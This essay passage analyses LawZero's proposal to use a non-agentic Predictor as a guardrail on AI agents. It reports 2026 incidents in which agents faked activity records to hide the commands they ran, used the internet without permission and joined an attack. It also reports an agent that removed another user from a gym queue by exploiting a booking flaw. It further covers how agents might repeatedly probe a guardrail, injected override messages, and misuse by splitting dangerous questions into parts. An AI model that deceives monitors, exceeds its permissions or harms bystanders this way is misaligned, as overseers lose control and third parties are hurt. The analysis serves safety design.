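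In *AI Scientists*, Bengio once proposed limiting AI to systems that suggest scientific theories and neither act nor have goals. He now accepts that companies may build agents anyway, and in *Introducing LawZero* he proposes using the predictor as a guardrail on them and to generate scientific hypotheses. He also wants to explore whether it could become the basis for safe agents.

The research job partly answers Gwern's point about learning, because ordinary code could use a predictor to choose experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment gives a positive result 90% of the time under the first theory and 10% under the second, while another gives 60% and 40%. The first experiment would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average and the second about 0.03, so the code would choose the first. But this code also selects actions for their effects, and Bengio and colleagues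 warn that such a system might tamper with the sources of its information. They would exclude such actions from the experiments it can consider.

A predictor used as a guardrail only has to be cheap and accurate enough for companies to tolerate it; it doesn't have to outcompete agents. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions to finish a job and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of them, it interrupts the job ten times. If a person had to review each interruption, the agent would lose much of the speed that made it attractive.

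### Guarding a more capable agent

The Predictor may be able to guard an agent that is better at planning than it is, because checking a plan can be easier than inventing one. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the problem, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. However, if the harm depends on something that only the agent has discovered, the Predictor could give an honest estimate of the risk that is far too low.

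A capable agent can also keep trying to get a harmful action past a guardrail. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in 10,000 and the agent proposes 10,000 independent variations, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so an agent that finds one blind spot might be able to use it repeatedly. Operators can limit the number of attempts and treat repeated blocked attempts as a warning about the agent.

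Another defence is to be stricter when the Predictor is unsure. Suppose the limit on the probability of harm is 1%, and the Predictor estimates 0.5% but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 3%. A guardrail that used only the estimate would allow the action. Heitzig suggests using the top of the range, and letting the guardrail refer an action to a person as well as allow or block it. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using more computation on doubtful cases, to reduce the uncertainty that an attacker might exploit. These measures would delay an agent most when it does something new, which is often when it is most useful.

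The labelled data may help against persuasion. If an agent writes that its patch is safe, the Predictor should treat this only as the agent's claim. It should treat a planted message that tells the AI to ignore its earlier instructions the same way. Bengio and colleagues expect this to provide partial protection, but they haven't tested it.

A guardrail also needs an accurate record of what the agent has done. Lu and Bengio report that in one of the 2026 incidents, agents developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. A guardrail that relied on such a record could accurately assess a command the agent hadn't run. Lu and Bengio recommend copying the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel that the agent can't alter.

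In a more ordinary failure, a user in Australia asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, removed the person at the front of the queue, and then couldn't undo the change. A guardrail that screened only for serious injuries would have allowed this, but a basic permission check in the booking system would have prevented it without any prediction.

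Lu and Bengio therefore treat the Predictor as one safeguard alongside limits on the agent's tools, independent checks and human review. This seems right, since the safety theorem doesn't show that the Predictor can detect every harmful plan from a stronger agent.

### Misuse and commercial pressure

The guardrail is in the scaffold, so someone who wanted to cause harm and obtained the Predictor's weights could write another scaffold without it. An honest Predictor would then estimate which of several harmful plans was most likely to work. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people might remove the guardrail for military or economic purposes, and they call for secure access and legal restrictions as well as technical guardrails.

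Secure access may not be enough, because a user can divide a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. Armstrong and O'Rourke were similarly concerned that short answers that are safe separately might be dangerous together. The guardrail in the 2026 design can take earlier questions as input, which would help if the user asked all the questions from one account.

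Companies could weaken the same protections for commercial reasons. Customers notice when a guardrail blocks a useful action but rarely when it prevents harm, so companies have an incentive to raise the limit or check fewer actions. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that competition was already favoring more autonomous systems. That June, LawZero (2025) presented its structure as a way to put safety ahead of commercial pressures.

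The incidents of 2026 show how slowly oversight can respond, though they don't establish that commercial pressure caused the delay. According to Lu and Bengio, OpenAI staff saw in May that agents were communicating and using the internet without permission, but didn't recognise the wider risk. Testing continued until security monitoring led to a broader investigation on 19 July. By then roughly 700 agents had taken part in an attack on another company. A warning from a Predictor would have helped only if someone had acted on it, or if the system had stopped the agents automatically.

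LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant, and they will first check the actions of other companies' models. This could give buyers some control that doesn't depend on the company that made the agent. But LawZero's customers will also want evidence that the guardrail works, and the obvious evidence is its record after release. To follow its own rules, LawZero would have to publish that record without using it to choose between versions of the Predictor.

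Bengio and colleagues think only international coordination can end the competition to build more autonomous AI. They hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits if safer systems can provide many of the benefits. Safer systems seem more likely to do so in medical research, where a good hypothesis is valuable even if people carry out the experiments, than in work that customers want an agent to finish on its own.
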